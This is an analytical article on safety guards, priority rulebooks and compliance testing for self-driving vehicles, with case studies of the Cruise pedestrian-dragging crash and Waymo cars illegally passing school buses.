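The collision rule considers only obstacles within a corridor around the planned path, because a guard that reacted to everything in a fixed box ahead would brake for parked cars and for oncoming traffic on bends. The corridor narrows when the network is already steering around an obstacle, so that the guard doesn't block the manoeuvre. One part of the rule uses objects that the cameras have identified, and another uses radar to detect anything solid, including things the network has no category for. In one scene, the network mistook a painted wall for open road and accelerated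 towards it, and the guard braked.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the system on *Fail2Drive*, which pairs familiar hazards with changed ones. They ran the 100 routes in each group three times.

| Result | Familiar, network alone | Familiar, with guard | Changed, network alone | Changed, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 93.3% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

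On the changed routes, the guard raised the number of successful runs from about 212 to 244 out of 300. If the runs were independent, that gain would be about three times its standard error, but repeated runs of the same route are not fully independent. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, collisions with fixed parts of the scene from 15.0% to 7.7%, and collisions with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%.

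The researchers ran the guarded system themselves but took the unguarded scores from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Both systems used the same trained network, but differences in computers or simulator set-ups could have affected the scores. The one-point drop in success on familiar routes amounts to only three runs, so it may not reflect a real difference.

The guard's main drawback is delay. It raised the share of routes with an infraction for driving too slowly from 72.3% to 92.0%, and the share of runs that exceeded the time limit by five to eight percentage points. This explains why the driving score barely moved on the changed routes, since it penalises a stalled car as well as a collision. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that benchmarks should treat a cautious stop and a crash as different kinds of outcome. That seems right when the alternative is hitting a pedestrian, although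 stopping in live traffic can also cause a crash. On Bench2Drive, another set of simulated hazards that the network already handled well, the guard lowered the success rate from 99.0% to 94.8%.

None of the five rules covers leaving the road. A car drifting gently onto the verge satisfies all of them unless an obstacle is in its path. The steering rule could even make the car leave the road if an engineer set its limit too low. At 15 metres per second, a bend with a 40-metre radius requires a sideways acceleration of 5.6 m/s², which dry tyres can usually provide. If the rule allowed only 4 m/s², the car's tightest turn at that speed would have a 56-metre radius, and the car would run wide.

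Patiño Idarraga and colleagues expect their procedure to extend to other hazards. Their current rules only restrict steering, but a rule for keeping the car on the road would sometimes have to require steering back towards it. The barrier condition that Xu and colleagues tested on model cars does this.

The guard also can't supply a route that the planner never proposed. In one scene, the network planned to drive into the oncoming lane. The only acceptable command left was to stop, so the car waited until the run timed out.

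### Giving the guard its own route planner

In *ARGUS*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a guard that can steer around an obstacle when the main planner fails to. It predicts how the car and nearby road users will move over the next three seconds and checks for three hazards: a collision, a missed stop sign or red light, and a car that has stalled for no valid reason. It enlarges the predicted outlines of other vehicles, up to twice their size, because predictions become less accurate further into the future.

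When Argus takes over, it searches a grid of one-metre squares for a path that avoids stationary obstacles and stays within the road boundaries. It sets the speed with a car-following formula that treats each hazard as a vehicle ahead. In one scene, UniAD stalled behind a parked vehicle, so Argus drove around the vehicle and then returned control to UniAD.

Argus raised the success rate on 220 Bench2Drive routes from 14.1% to 39.6% for UniAD, from 14.6% to 32.7% for TCP, and from 17.3% to 39.1% for VAD, another end-to-end network. Collisions per kilometre fell by about half on average. Wang and colleagues report that Argus prevented 64.38% of violations across two benchmarks.

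Their headline gain of 150% in driving score is less informative because it averages a 54% gain on the 220 routes with a 247% gain on 20 much longer ones, where every system scored close to zero. UniAD's score on the long routes rose from 0.50 to 2.11 out of 100, and no system completed any of them successfully.

Wang and colleagues also argue formally that Argus keeps the car in a safe state or returns it to one, provided that perception and the model of the car's motion are accurate. They tested part of this by giving Argus exact positions from the simulator. UniAD then had 3.90 collisions per kilometre on the 220 routes, compared with 4.90 with camera-based perception, so faulty perception cannot explain most of the remaining collisions.

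Other assumptions may have failed instead. Argus has to predict how other people will move, and its proof for the replacement driver covers only stalling and rear-end collisions with vehicles ahead. Its speed formula also assumes braking of 20 m/s², about twice what ordinary tyres can achieve on a dry road.

Argus treats the road boundary as a limit on its own route, but it doesn't take over just because the network's trajectory crosses that boundary.

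### Waymo's validation layer

In its 2026 account, Waymo says its driverless cars use an "independent onboard validation layer" to check every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. It calls the layer both "AI-based" and a "hard backstop".

These descriptions are compatible if a learned component estimates facts, such as whether a light is red, and fixed code rejects any trajectory that would cross the stop line on red. The rule is then hard, but it depends on an estimate that can be wrong. Alternatively, a learned component might evaluate whole trajectories and reject those it classifies as dangerous. The vehicle would still have to obey each rejection, but nobody could state in advance exactly which trajectories the layer would reject. Waymo says the layer incorporates reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, which suggests that learned components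 do more than detect traffic lights. Waymo doesn't say which checks use fixed rules.

It is also unclear how independent the layer is, because the decoder in Waymo's 2025 account produces both the trajectories and signals for checking them. If the layer relies on those signals, an error in the shared model could affect both the trajectory and the check. The layer may have other inputs that Waymo doesn't describe.

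The public descriptions indicate that Waymo considers a separate check necessary even with a very capable learned driver, but they don't show that the check guarantees that the car will follow any particular rule. Waymo had already described the check publicly when one of its vehicles drove into the flooded lane in San Antonio. Either the check had no effective rule about deep water, or it failed to detect that the rule applied.

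### Parallel systems from NVIDIA and Mobileye

Some developers run a second driving system beside the learned one. In NVIDIA's software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, an end-to-end network does the main driving while a "classical safety stack" runs in parallel and adds guardrails. According to NVIDIA's product page, this second system has its own perception and planning, so it could catch errors that a guard using the network's perception would miss.

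RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports how the car chooses between the two systems' paths, based on a demonstration by Sarah Tariq, an NVIDIA vice president. The car takes the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the network's. If this choice trades safety against comfort, the classical system acts more like a source of competing paths than a check that can reject the network's path. "Usually" could mean that the car takes the classical system's path once a minute or once a month.

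Both systems run on a single chip, according to RoboHorizon, so a fault in that chip could disable both. The CLA's system is also a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise, so its safety record will reflect the driver's interventions as well as the classical system's.

Mobileye publishes more of the reasoning behind its design. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, begin with a car whose camera, radar and lidar systems each decide whether to brake. Braking whenever any one system decides to would roughly triple the number of unnecessary stops, as Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* (2025) notes. A majority vote avoids this, but it works only for yes-or-no questions. If the three systems each place the lane in a slightly different position, there is no majority.

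Mobileye gives the systems different jobs. A "primary" system predicts where the lane is, a "guardian" checks whether that prediction is valid, and a "fallback" makes its own prediction. The car uses the primary's prediction if the guardian accepts it, and otherwise uses the fallback's.

Suppose each system fails with probability ε, independently of the others. The car uses a wrong prediction in three cases:

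- the primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it, with probability ε²;
- the primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it and the fallback is also wrong, with probability ε²(1 − ε);
- the primary is right, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong, also with probability ε²(1 − ε).

The combined error rate is 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as that of a majority vote among three systems. If ε is one in a thousand, this is about three in a million. A false alarm from the guardian does little harm, because the car then follows the fallback's lane prediction, which is usually right.

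As with a second kerb detector, the benefit depends on the systems failing independently. If snow makes all three systems fail together in one case in 10,000, the combined error rate is more than 30 times the calculated figure. Mobileye's *AV Safety* page announced in May 2026 that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had certified Mobileye's safety approach for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The certification does not measure how often the systems fail together.

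According to Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, Mobileye's network has an end-to-end output that produces driving commands directly, which they consider acceptable as a less reliable backup. NVIDIA instead uses the learned network as the main system and the classical system as support.

### The cost of false alarms

A guard that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it wrongly raises an alarm once in a million checks, it intervenes needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. Someone who drives an hour a day would experience this about once a month. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each driving ten hours a day, would have about 360 needless interventions daily. If the guard checks five rules that each have this error rate and raise false alarms at different times, one car would have a needless intervention every 5.6 hours on average.

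Even a very accurate guard may raise mostly false alarms, because real dangers are rare. If the planner proposed something dangerous once in 1,000 hours and the guard always caught it, there would still be 36 false alarms for each real one. In tests of Argus, about 64% of takeovers were necessary on average, but the routes contained many staged hazards. The proportion would probably be much lower in ordinary traffic.

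The harm from a false alarm depends on how the guard responds. Easing off the throttle for a tenth of a second is harmless, while emergency braking on a motorway could cause the vehicle behind to crash into the car. A developer can reserve the harshest responses for the clearest dangers, but a milder response will sometimes be too weak when an uncertain danger turns out to be real.

Another option is to wait for several alarms in a row before acting, but this helps less when errors persist from one check to the next. A plastic bag that looks like a solid object will probably still look like one a tenth of a second later. If half of all false alarms persist into the next check, requiring two in a row only doubles the interval from 28 hours to 56. If errors were independent, the interval would grow to about 28 million hours.

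Waiting also delays the response to real dangers. In a small test with UniAD on ten routes, Wang and colleagues varied how many recent checks Argus considers and how many of them must raise an alarm. Precision is the share of takeovers that were necessary, and recall is the share of violations that Argus anticipated.

| Recent checks considered | Alarm threshold | Precision | Recall | Routes completed successfully |
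|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 30% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 60% |
| 10 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 20% |

Acting on a single alarm caught every violation, but most of the resulting takeovers were unnecessary. Waiting for eight alarms missed half of the violations. The middle setting did best, although ten routes are too few to determine the right values. Each check took an average of 365 milliseconds when Argus built its view of the scene from camera images. At that rate, four checks in a real car would take about 1.5 seconds, in which a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 22 metres.

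Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of learned planners, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that an overly strict guard can make a vehicle freeze, while an overly permissive one filters out little. A guard can also hide weaknesses in the planner, since a good overall result may depend on frequent interventions. They recommend that researchers report what triggers the guard, how often it intervenes and how it affects progress, comfort and violations. SafetyNet's figure of 7.9% of driving time is an example of how often a guard intervenes. A comparable figure from Waymo would show how much of its driving depends on the validation layer.

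## Exceptions and conflicts between rules

A guard that enforces "never leave the roadway" without exceptions will sometimes keep a vehicle on the roadway when it should leave. For example, a police officer at a crash may direct traffic onto the verge, and a truck with a failing tyre has to stop on the shoulder, which is not legally part of the roadway. Similarly, if a parked van blocks a lane beside a solid line, a car that never crosses the line will wait until the van moves. In each case two reasonable rules conflict, and the developer has to decide in advance which one takes priority.

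### A wrong-way vehicle on a motorway

Bagnell names wrong-way traffic as one of the rare scenarios for which Aurora writes invariants, but he does not say what they require the truck to do. Suppose a truck is in the right-hand lane of a two-lane carriageway, travelling at 25 metres per second. It detects a car 200 metres ahead, coming towards it in the same lane at the same speed. The truck has three possible responses:

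- Brake in its lane. At 4 m/s², the vehicles meet after five seconds, when the truck has slowed to 5 metres per second and the car is still doing 25.
- Change to the left lane, where another car is close behind. That car would be left with a gap of 15 metres, and the truck's rules require 40.
- Take the shoulder, which puts the truck's whole width of 2.6 metres outside the roadway.

| Response | "Do not collide" (closing speed at impact) | "Stay on the roadway" (distance past the edge) | "Leave others a safe gap" (shortfall) |
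|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 30 m/s | 0 | 0 |
| Change lane | 0 | 0 | 25 m |
| Take the shoulder | 0 | 2.6 m | 0 |

Every response breaks one of the three rules. If all three are hard constraints, the planner rejects every candidate and resorts to its usual fallback, a controlled stop, which here means braking in the lane and colliding head-on.

### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) proposes a way to choose between imperfect plans. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues used it on the self-driving cars of their company, nuTonomy. Each rule gives every possible outcome a score, which is 0 if the outcome complies and rises with the severity of the violation. A rulebook is a set of such rules with priorities between them. It never excludes an outcome altogether, because sometimes all the outcomes are bad and the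 vehicle still has to pick the least bad.

Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-priority rule that *x* violates less. When the rules form a single ranked list, the planner compares how much each outcome violates the top rule and moves down the list only to break a tie.

Take this list for the truck:

1. Do not collide.
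2. Stay on the roadway.
3. Leave others a safe gap.

Braking in the lane is the worst response because it is the only one that results in a collision. Changing lanes and moving onto the shoulder both score 0 on the top rule, so the roadway rule decides between them, and the truck changes lanes. If the developer swaps the second and third rules, the truck moves onto the shoulder in the same situation.

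The developer can also leave those two rules unranked. Braking is still the worst response, but neither of the other two ranks above the other, so the planner may choose between them on other grounds, such as comfort. Censi and colleagues intend this freedom. Ideally, they would have national regulations set the main priorities after public debate and let developers settle the rest. Some pairs of rules may have no agreed ranking. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example.

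"Never leave the roadway" is no longer an invariant once a higher rule can override it. The truck may leave the roadway whenever every alternative would break a more important rule. Perception errors can also trigger the override. If the software mistakes a reflection for an oncoming car, the collision rule can override the roadway rule and send the truck onto the shoulder.

A strict rule order also causes problems when risks are very small. If the chance of a collision on a quiet motorway is two in a billion in the lane and one in a billion on the shoulder, a planner that compares these chances under this order would always drive on the shoulder. The developer therefore has to set a risk level below which the collision rule counts as satisfied.

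### Whose fault the collision is

Now suppose there is no shoulder and the car in the left lane is alongside, so the truck would hit it by changing lanes. Censi and colleagues split the collision rule in two and put avoiding collisions that the vehicle causes ahead of avoiding collisions that somebody else causes. Under that order, the truck brakes and stays in its lane, even though this leads to a head-on collision, for which the wrong-way driver is responsible. Aurora's rule against causing a new collision to avoid an expected one leads to the same choice.

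The ranking is easy to defend when the two collisions are equally severe, since it protects people who have done nothing wrong. But a strict order would also require the truck to accept a head-on impact at 30 metres per second to avoid scraping the other car's mirror, because any violation of the higher rule outweighs even the most severe violation of the lower one.

### Weighted sums

The common alternative to ranking the rules is to minimize a weighted sum of their violations, as a planner with soft constraints does. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats this as a special case of a rulebook in which all the rules have equal rank.

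In a weighted sum, many small penalties can outweigh a grave one. Suppose the left lane is full, so the truck can only brake, which leads to a collision, or take the shoulder. The collision carries a penalty of 300 points. Taking the shoulder adds 130 for leaving the roadway, 70 for sharp steering, 60 for the rough surface and 50 for the delay before the truck can rejoin traffic. The total is 310, so the planner chooses the collision.

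Weights can reproduce a strict order if each rule counts only as kept or broken. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for driving systems, gives each rule a weight of 2^*m*, where *m* is the number of rules ranked below it. The truck's three rules then have weights of 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule is penalised more than breaking both of the others. But this penalises the truck equally for having a corner ten centimetres over the edge and for being in a ditch. If the weights multiply the size of each violation instead, a large enough breach of a lower-ranked rule can again outweigh a small breach of a higher-ranked one.

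People sometimes prefer a drive that breaks a higher-ranked rule. In *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021), 14 people compared two drives through the same scene. One passed far too close to a vehicle on its right. The other strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road, which broke a higher-ranked rule. All 14 preferred the second drive, although the rulebook ranked it lower.

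Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a breach of a higher rule if it falls below a threshold learned from data. For the roadway rule, a threshold of ten centimetres would let the truck put a wheel over the edge to leave another vehicle more room. The truck could also do this at any other time, so the threshold has the same effect as moving the edge ten centimetres outwards.

### Exceptions written into the rule

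Lawyers usually handle conflicts by writing exceptions. The roadway rule might become "never leave the roadway, unless an officer directs traffic off it, a fault forces the vehicle to stop, an emergency vehicle needs to pass, or a collision is otherwise unavoidable". A rule written this way is easy to read, and each exception applies only where its author meant it to.

Exceptions become difficult to handle when several apply together. An officer may wave the truck onto a verge where somebody is standing, so the exception for officers needs its own exception. Four circumstances that may each be present or absent give 16 combinations, and ten give 1,024.

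Ranking takes fewer decisions. Helou and colleagues count *n*(*n* − 1)/2 relations between *n* rules, which is 45 for ten and 91 for the 14 in their study. The relations are still hard to get right because there are so many possible orders. Chang and colleagues put the number at more than 10^35 for their 19 rules, so they sort the rules into seven groups, such as safety-critical rules and passenger comfort, and rank the groups. That leaves 5,040 strict orders, few enough for a computer to try them all.

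One priority order for the rules may not suit every vehicle or situation. Chang and colleagues note that progress may rank above keeping to the correct side of the road for an ambulance on duty, and that keeping distance should have higher priority for a car with weakened brakes. These exceptions apply to the order instead of to a single rule.

The two methods can also work together. In *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), the vehicle has right of way at a junction by default, but a higher-priority rule removes that right if the vehicle's light is red. The software follows the highest-priority rule whose conditions hold, so an engineer can add an exception without rewriting the default.

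### Agreement with human judgement

Helou and colleagues tested how well an expert ranking of 14 driving rules matches what people consider reasonable. They simulated 576 drives through 92 traffic scenes and asked 65 experienced drivers to compare the drives in pairs, which produced 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs. The experts had ranked the rules without seeing any of these judgements.

The experts' rulebook could not compare 118 of the pairs. On the rest, it agreed with the drivers' combined judgement 78.9% of the time, not far below the individual drivers' median of 84.1%. A random forest, a learned model that is much harder to interpret, reached 82.3%.

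In a scene where the car had to hit either a pedestrian or a vehicle, the random forest and a simpler learned model both ranked hitting the pedestrian as the better option. Of the 34 people who judged the scene, 29 chose hitting the vehicle. The rulebook also ranked hitting the vehicle as better, and it cannot make the learned models' mistake because its top rule protects pedestrians and cyclists.

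Chang and colleagues tested their own rulebook on the same data and reached 80.9% agreement. Their default order puts avoiding collisions first, then keeping to the road, then keeping clearance from others. Under this order, the truck changes lane. When they searched for the best order of the rule groups for each scene, keeping the safety-critical rules on top, agreement rose to 86%. They appear to have scored each order on the same judgements they used to choose it, so 86% is closer to an upper limit than to a prediction for new scenes.

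Some of that disagreement concerns responsibility. In one scene, several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The default order favours swerving to give them more room, but most people wanted the car to stay on course because the pedestrians had created the situation.

A rule's wording matters as well as its rank. When Chang and colleagues checked whether the car's centre, rather than its whole body, was on the correct side of the road, the rulebook's preference changed for 69 pairs. In the truck's case, if the map counts the shoulder as drivable and the rule refers to the drivable area, taking the shoulder breaks none of the three rules, so the truck takes it under either order.

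These tests cover a narrow range of driving. The scenes had sunny weather and no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the other road users did not react to the car. People also judged from videos what looked reasonable, which does not establish what is safe.

### Language models that read the traffic code

Writing rules and exceptions by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. The 2025 review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* describes models that translate traffic rules into temporal logic and others that look up the regulations for the vehicle's current situation.

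A model that does this has to work out when each legal provision applies. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu et al., 2026) tested this on 310 provisions from Chinese traffic law. A language model had to label each provision with the situations it covers, chosen from 227 options such as "T-intersection". With prompting alone, the model found about 96% of the correct labels, but only 19% of the labels it gave were correct. For example, it often added "crosswalk" to provisions that mentioned traffic lights but not crosswalks.

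Jian and colleagues then trained a short prompt for each label. The share of the model's labels that were correct rose to 76%, and the model still found 95% of the labels it should have. In a vehicle, a wrong label could make the system apply a rule where it does not belong, and a missing label could make it leave out a rule or an exception.

They also had the model state what each provision requires or forbids, and scored its answers by how closely their wording and meaning matched a human-written version. These scores are a weak test of a safety rule, because "may stop on the shoulder" and "may not stop on the shoulder" share nearly all their words, so a person would still have to check each rule before a guard enforced it.

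A language model can at best recover the exceptions that legislators wrote down. It may find that Texas allows a driver to use the shoulder to avoid a collision, but the traffic code will not rank using the shoulder against cutting in front of another car.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Even a well-chosen order of rules works only if the software has the relevant facts. A car that is allowed to cross a solid line to pass a parked van must be able to tell the van from a queue at a red light. A truck that obeys police officers has to recognise them and their gestures. An opinion article in Streetsblog USA argues that US regulators should make manufacturers demonstrate what their vehicles do in such cases.

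A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows what can happen when a self-driving system lacks a fact it needs. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. This account comes from a report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

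The law firm examined what Cruise had told regulators but did not examine safety engineering. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the car's actions from the firm's report and its attached technical analysis. The car hit the woman at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over, and it reached 7.7 miles per hour with her underneath. It stopped early only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the car's motion. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

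Pulling over after a minor collision is a sensible rule, since it clears the lane and protects the passengers. But the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and did not detect the person underneath the car. An exception such as "unless a person is under the car" would not have helped, because the software would not have applied it. Ranking the protection of people above clearing the lane would not have helped either, because the software would have predicted no harm from pulling over.

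A rule against moving while a pedestrian's location was unknown could have worked. The car had correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact and then lost track of her. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should not move until it has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone under the vehicle. He also recommends waiting briefly for remote staff, who in this case connected within five seconds of the impact. The drawback is that cars will sometimes block a lane after a harmless bump. He suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have pushed Cruise towards moving its cars quickly after a collision.

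Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the US road-safety regulator's summary of its investigation, Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car stationary. Cruise has since closed, so there is no long record on public roads of how well the new behaviour worked in other collisions.

### Do invariants turn into patches?

Fixes made after a failure are the kind of patch that Urmson expects will make end-to-end systems unmaintainable. They may also fail. FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road* reports that a Texas school district counted five more cases of Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses after the company said it had updated its software.

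The same objection applies to Aurora. Bagnell's two examples, wrong-way traffic and drivers who run red lights, are specific situations, and there are many rare situations like them. If each needs its own invariant, and each invariant needs exceptions, Aurora's rules could grow in the way Urmson describes.

Urmson answers that Aurora starts from a framework and takes its hard rules from the traffic code. This limits the number of rules, but the limit may be high. The 310 provisions that Jian and colleagues took from Chinese law form 47,895 pairs. Most pairs never apply at the same moment, but somebody has to find the ones that do. Jian and colleagues also describe hand-written rule bases as costly to maintain when the law changes.

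Adding a rule can be unsafe even within a framework. Censi and colleagues prove that a new rule preserves a rulebook's existing choices if it ranks below all the others. But a new safety rule usually belongs near the top, where it can reverse decisions that engineers have already tested. An explicit order at least shows which rules the new one outranks, so engineers know which tests to repeat. If engineers instead patch a network's output, a rule's priority may depend on which code runs last.

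How fast the number of rules grows probably depends on how general they are. The truck's three ranked rules produced a response to the wrong-way car without mentioning wrong-way cars, and they would also cover a fallen tree or a car that spins into the lane. A rule to take the shoulder when a vehicle approaches the wrong way covers only that situation and fails when the shoulder is occupied. Bagnell's "don't depart the roadway" is general, but the invariants for rare scenarios sound more specific. Aurora has not published how many rules of each kind it has or how the number has changed since 2024.

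## Testing compliance, and the record on public roads

After writing a rule, ranking it against the others and building a guard to enforce it, a developer still has to show that the vehicle obeys it. That takes evidence that the rule's logic is correct, its inputs are accurate, and its assumptions match real road conditions.

### Logic, inputs and assumptions

One rule might require a truck to stay behind the stop line while the light is red. Its logic is a small piece of code that receives the state of the light and a trajectory, and accepts or rejects the trajectory. If the light can be red, yellow, green or unknown, and the trajectory either crosses the line or doesn't, there are eight cases. An engineer can check all eight in a few minutes, and more test driving would add nothing to that check.

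The rule for stopping at a red light depends on two inputs, the state of the light and the position of the stop line. No proof can establish that a network reads these correctly from a camera image, so engineers compare its output with labelled recordings and count the errors. If the network mistakes a red light for green once in 50,000 times, a truck can run a red light that often, however good the rule's logic is.

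The assumptions are what the developer took for granted, such as that the brakes can deliver 4 m/s² or that the signal the software found is the one for the truck's lane. The developer's tests often share these assumptions because the same people designed them. A mistaken assumption may therefore be discovered only on the road, after the logic and the inputs have passed every test.

### What a clean record shows

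Suppose a vehicle meets *n* red lights and obeys them all. If it actually runs a red light with probability *p*, independently each time, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually reject a value of *p* that would produce the clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the highest rate that fits the record is

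*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system completes *n* trials without a violation, the upper limit on its violation rate is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, though the real rate may be far lower. After 10,000 clean trials, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Showing that it is below one in a million takes three million clean trials. A single violation raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer needs nearly 60% more trials to support the same claim.

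By this measure, even a perfect roadway score on NAVSIM's 12,146 scenes would be consistent with a system that leaves the roadway in up to one scene in 4,000. Bagnell writes that Aurora simulated fatal tractor-trailer collisions from 2018 to 2022 on the route between Dallas and Houston, and found that none would have happened with its system driving. He doesn't say how many collisions it simulated. If there were 30, the result would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10% in similar situations.

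In the formula, *n* is the number of times the truck meets a situation where the rule applies, and miles driven are a poor substitute. A truck that drives 100,000 miles without meeting a flooded road has not tested a rule about floods. The trials also have to be independent. If a truck passes each of 100 junctions 100 times, and its behaviour depends only on the junction, then *n* is 100 rather than 10,000 and the limit is 3%.

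Strictly speaking, a software update also resets *n* to zero, because the new version might behave differently. A developer can carry the old evidence over only by showing that the update doesn't affect compliance with the rule.

### Aurora's claim about test data

Bagnell claims that verifying a system with readable internal predictions takes "exponentially smaller quantities of data". He explains that when Aurora tests whether its software identifies the colour of a traffic light, it doesn't have to consider every combination of what other vehicles might be doing.

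Suppose a decision depends on four predictions: the colour of the light, the road edge, the speed of the car ahead and a pedestrian's next move. Each has to work in ten conditions. Testing the predictions separately takes 4 × 10 = 40 tests, while testing every combination of conditions takes 10⁴ = 10,000. If each test requires 3,000 error-free trials to support an error rate of at most one in 1,000, the totals are 120,000 and 30 million trials. A fifth prediction would add ten separate tests but multiply the number of combinations by ten, so the saving from testing separately grows exponentially with the number of predictions.

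The 40 tests are enough only if the errors don't interact. A traffic-light detector may work in all ten of its conditions and still mistake a fire engine's flashing lamp for a red signal. If fire engines appear only in the tests for vehicle speed, none of the 40 tests will reveal this. Engineers can instead test all 600 pairs of conditions from different predictions. Each scene covers six pairs, so this takes at least 100 scenes, still far fewer than 10,000. But it can miss an error that occurs only when three conditions are present at once.

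Correct predictions can also lead to a wrong decision, because the planner receives all four together. A hard rule that uses only one or two predictions has few cases to check. A learned ranker can respond to any combination of the four, so testing the predictions separately does not test its decisions. Bagnell's argument is therefore stronger for invariants than for the learned part, which does most of Aurora's driving.

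The comparison also exaggerates the burden on developers of end-to-end systems. The 3/*n* limit does not depend on how many combinations exist. Three million clean encounters, sampled at random from real traffic, put the upper limit on the average violation rate at one in a million, whether there are 40 combinations or 10,000. The larger number matters if the goal is assurance about every combination, including those that random sampling almost never produces. That is Bagnell's concern, but he publishes no figures on how much test data either approach has needed.

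### The school-bus rule

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to remain stopped. This rule looks like a good candidate for an invariant because the bus has flashing red lights and a stop-sign arm, and a car complies by staying stopped.

In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes how it came to investigate Waymo's compliance. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo car approached a stopped bus from a side street. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side, past the extended stop arm and children getting off. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October. It noted that Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had likely happened before.

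Waymo said that in the Atlanta incident, the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and the lights and stop sign were not visible from there, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

The news from Atlanta prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review video from its buses. The bus drivers had not reported any violations by Waymo cars, but cameras on the buses had filmed some, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. In a letter to Waymo on 20 November, the district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, 2025). In one, the car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

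### Two rules in the wrong order

Waymo explained the violations to NHTSA in December in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). According to the report, Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car waited for a bus, the software could classify the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way.

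These features had existed for some time without causing the problem. The problem appeared with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. Most of the fleet received that release in mid-September. The new predictions made the software more likely to classify a waiting car as blocking someone.

Waymo thus blames the order of two rules and a change in the predictions that feed one of them. It does not claim that the cars failed to detect the buses or their signals. Testing each part separately could easily have missed the fault, since the new prediction method may have been more accurate overall and the rule about blocking priority vehicles had not changed. Waymo does not mention in the report whether its validation layer checked the trajectories that took the cars past the buses.

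The explanation may not cover every violation. Waymo links 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, but the Austin district had counted 19 violations by then. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta schools have recorded nine violations since May 2025. Any of those that happened before the August release must have had another cause.

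### Violations after the fix

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated all affected cars so that they no longer prioritized staying out of the bus's way over staying stopped for it. It filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December.

On 5 November Waymo had also told the Austin district in a letter that software updates were in place. Five of the 19 violations came after that letter, and the district concluded that the updates were not working. It demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. But NewsNation dates the latest of those violations to 14 November, when Waymo was still installing the update. The cars involved may not have had it yet, so the violations show that Waymo's assurance was premature but not that the update failed.

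The later violations are harder to explain. According to the district's account in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving*, a Waymo car passed a bus on 1 December that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo met the district that month to review data on the buses' light patterns. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four violations between the November update and late January. Waymo had refused to suspend service during school hours.

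The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot impose rules, details one of these later cases in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). According to the report, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus on 12 January 2026 and asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

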